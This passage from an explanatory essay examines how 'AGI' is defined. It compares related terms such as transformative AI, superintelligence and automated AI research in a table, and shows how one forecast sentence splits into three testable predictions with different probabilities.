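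Hendrycks and colleagues call the term "frustratingly nebulous" and give it a testable definition. Their distinction between human-level and economy-level AI would prevent some confusion, but other people would have to adopt their definition, and Goldfeder and colleagues treat it as one more in a list of definitions. Hendrycks and colleagues also say that their score does not directly predict automation, which is what many people want to know about when they ask about AGI.

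The article in Asterisk shows how a definition can help even if few others adopt it. Its authors had spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and found none. Once they had defined "strong AGI", they could state what they agreed on. They thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and that before then AI would probably match experts on most existing benchmarks but might still be unable to book a flight reliably. The definition also made their longer-term disagreement clearer. The *AI 2027* team's median dates for strong AGI were 2030, 2033 and 2035, while Narayanan and Kapoor did not expect it any time soon. The definition took only a few lines and needed to work only for that article, but the article still had to warn readers that other people call the same thing ASI, superintelligence or just AGI.

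### What the alternatives would measure

Writers often mix "AGI" with several other terms already in use. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) has "AGI" in its title but addresses people preparing for "transformative AI".

| Term | What it marks | How to test it | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI | Matching a person across many abilities | Give people and the system the same tasks | Hendrycks and colleagues, to explain what they mean by AGI |
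| Powerful AI | Outstanding abilities, such as proving unsolved theorems, plus the freedom to act online and direct experiments | Test each ability; check separately what people allow the system to do | Dario Amodei of Anthropic |
| Transformative AI | Very large effects on society | Measure the effects afterwards | Predd and colleagues |
| General-purpose AI | A wide range of tasks, not necessarily at human level | Check the range of tasks; the EU also uses training computation as a guide | EU law |
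| Superintelligence | Abilities far above people's in most or all respects | Compare the system with the best people in every field | Toner, OpenAI, and US officials in a looser sense |
| Advanced Machine Intelligence | A design with models of the world, memory, planning, reasoning and built-in safety | Test each component; there is no agreed pass mark | Yann LeCun |
| Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence | Learning to outperform people at any task, and learning useful tasks they cannot do | Measure the speed of learning on a chosen set of tasks | Goldfeder and colleagues |
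| Automated AI research | AI that develops better AI without human researchers | See whether progress continues when people stop contributing | Toner and the authors of the Asterisk article |

These terms mean different things. "Transformative AI" suits someone who cares about effects, but nobody can confidently apply it to a system on the day of its release. "Powerful AI" combines what a system can do with what people let it do, so a company could make a model "powerful" just by giving it internet access. LeCun's "Advanced Machine Intelligence" describes a way of building AI. In the talk that Language Log transcribes, he asks for systems that learn how the world works from sensory input and are "controllable and safe by design". An equally capable system built another way might not count.

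"Automated AI research" is the most specific term in the table, but its boundary is also unclear. For example, a company might call its research automated if AI runs every experiment while people choose the questions.

### One sentence about AGI written three ways

"We will have AGI by 2030" could mean any of the following:

- By the end of 2030, one AI system will score 100 per cent on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues.
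- By the end of 2030, a company will develop a leading AI model without any human researchers.
- By the end of 2030, one AI system will be able to learn any job that people do at a computer, as quickly as a competent new employee and at lower cost.

The first prediction is the easiest to check, but we would learn little about jobs from it. The second matters most to people who fear runaway progress. It could come true even if the system failed at hearing a musical beat and so missed the full marks that the first requires. The third matters most to workers and governments and is the hardest to test, because someone would have to choose the jobs and follow the system for months.

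More precise predictions also make it clearer how confident a forecaster is. Suppose she gives each of the three predictions a 50 per cent chance and treats them as independent. The chance that at least one comes true is then 87.5 per cent, and the chance that all three do is 12.5 per cent. If she only says how likely "AGI" is, her listeners cannot tell which of these numbers she means. In practice the three events would tend to happen together, which would bring the numbers closer, but they would be equal only if none of the events could happen without the others. Separate predictions also let someone accept the first and reject the third.

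The original sentence covers possibilities that the more precise ones leave out. A system might transform medicine and still fail all three tests, and the forecaster might reasonably want to count it as AGI. The precise versions are also longer and harder to picture. Toner quotes the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who complains that people's eyes glaze over at phrases like "cognitive tasks" and that people interpret such phrases very differently. "Competent" and "any job" in the third version could cause the same problems.

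Toner recommends that people who expect a radical transformation use vivid milestones instead, such as a civilisation whose energy output grows tenfold every year. Such events would be hard to miss, but a government that wanted to retrain its office workers would need a much earlier sign of change.
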